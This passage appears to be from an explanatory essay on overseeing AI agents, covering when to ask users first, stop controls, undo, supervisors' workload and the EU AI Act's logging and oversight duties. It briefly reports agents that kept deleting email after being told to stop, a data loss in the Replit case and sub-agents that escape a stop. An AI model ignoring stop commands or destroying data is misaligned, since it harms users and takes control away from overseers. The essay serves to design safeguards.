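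The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The single analysis always had the highest or lowest result, chosen to test whether people would stick with it, whereas an agent will often pick one nearer the middle. Human experts had also worked out the alternatives in advance, so the experiment tested whether people use alternatives when they see them, but not whether an agent can find the ones that matter.

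### Asking first or showing afterwards

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encourage designers to consider showing users a set of possibilities at the end instead of interrupting them with questions, because people don't want to answer a question about every assumption. Their experiment compared showing several analyses with showing one, and the agent never asked first, so it doesn't show which approach is better. Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with no help.

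A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends on how hard the choice is to undo. Let *q* be the cost to the user of answering a question in advance, *v* the cost of reading about the choice afterwards, *p* the chance that she would have chosen differently, and *R* the cost of changing the result. Asking first is cheaper when

*q* < *v* + *pR*.

Suppose the employee values her time at $1 a minute, answering a question takes her two minutes including the interruption, and reading about a choice afterwards takes one. Asking then costs $2. If there is an even chance that she wants a changeable ticket, and replacing the one the agent bought would waste $620, showing her the choice afterwards costs an average of $1 + 0.5 × $620 = $311, so the agent should ask first. If the choice is the layout of her itinerary, which she can change for $1, and there is again an even chance that she wants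 something different, showing her afterwards costs an average of $1.50, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

The calculation makes showing her the choice afterwards look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance that she won't notice it. People who reviewed agents' finished work often missed errors. If the agent asks first instead, it may not yet know what to ask. Before it has searched, it can ask whether her plans might change, but not whether flexibility is worth $90 to her.

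An agent can combine the two approaches for purchases. After its research and before it pays, it could show her three complete trips: one for $1,390, one for $1,480 with a changeable ticket, and one for $1,750 at the conference hotel, in case her employer will raise the budget. She would see the alternatives while all were still available. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that the overhead of producing alternatives needs more study, particularly for purchases and irreversible tasks. It should be modest for travel, because an agent can compare fares without buying them.

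### Stopping and undoing

When Summer Yue told her agent to stop deleting email, her messages reached the model as more text to take into account. A dependable stop control has to make the harness end the loop and block further tool calls, or cancel the agent's passwords and other credentials, so that stopping doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message.

Stopping the main agent may not stop its sub-agents. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic circuit breaker that cancels credentials along the whole chain at once if monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. Access is much easier to cancel if each sub-agent's permission depends on the main agent's, as it would under their rule for passing on permissions, than if the main agent has given out card details.

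An agent can also act faster than its user can stop it. At 20 actions a minute, it will take 60 more while she spends three minutes getting to the right computer. Delays built into the actions can help. If a mail program waits ten minutes before sending, or keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the user can change her mind after the agent has acted. Because these actions can be reversed for a time, she needs fewer approval prompts.

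Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. If the employee had stopped her agent just after it cancelled the conference hotel, she would have had nowhere to stay. An agent that reserved the new room before it cancelled the old one could be stopped safely at any point.

To undo a change, somebody needs a copy of what was there before. *Before the First Edit?* reports that three public session records listed backups but didn't contain the data needed to restore them, although the developers' own copies may have been complete. In the Replit case, the backup worked, but neither the agent nor Jason Lemkin knew that it would. A company that promises users an undo button should test it before they need it and tell them what it covers, since some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read, can't be undone.

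### An overseer with time and skill

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *span of control* from research on management, where it means the number of workers that one manager can supervise effectively. They want to know how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many mistakes. No general figure exists, but the answer must depend heavily on how often the agents need a decision. In the Python experiment, people who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, including repairs. If every decision took that long and each agent needed two an hour, one person could keep up with

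60 / (2 × 10.8) ≈ 2.8

agents, so two in practice. If each agent needed one decision every five hours, the same person could keep up with 27. Companies that want one employee to supervise dozens of agents therefore have to place their checks carefully, or accept that she will approve most requests without really looking.

The overseer also has to know enough to disagree with the agent. Tomašev and colleagues recommend training people to evaluate agents and spot their failures. To keep skills from fading, they suggest that a system occasionally give people work an agent could have done, and require experts to explain their judgements in detail. The employee might book one trip in five herself, which would remind her what a changeable ticket costs. This would waste some time, and Tomašev and colleagues offer no evidence on how much practice would be enough.

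They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, which researchers call a *moral crumple zone*. Someone who has ten seconds for each approval, or whose manager expects her never to refuse one, is responsible for actions she doesn't control.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these needs legal duties, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The December 2027 date would probably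 apply to a company's agent for screening job applicants, while an agent that books conference trips probably isn't high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, so an agent's own summary of its work presumably wouldn't count. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 19 therefore wouldn't require the company behind a main agent to keep a log that only an outside booking service holds. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months, according to FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026). Six months is long enough for most disputes over a purchase.

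Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it and detect anomalies. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state" (text published by activeMind.legal). These provisions suit a system that recommends whom to hire better than an agent that writes to the applicants. A manager can reverse a recommendation before anyone acts on it, but not a rejection letter that an applicant has read. The power to override an agent is therefore of little use unless its actions are checked beforehand.

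Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more general. Arora and colleagues cite it for broad qualities such as safety, security, explainability and accountability, and argue that developers must turn these into specific monitors, logs and tests before releasing an agent.

The AI Act also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing this bias. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of it. Deployers must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. With an agent, the provider usually designs the approval prompts, while the deployer decides how many one person has to answer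 in an hour.
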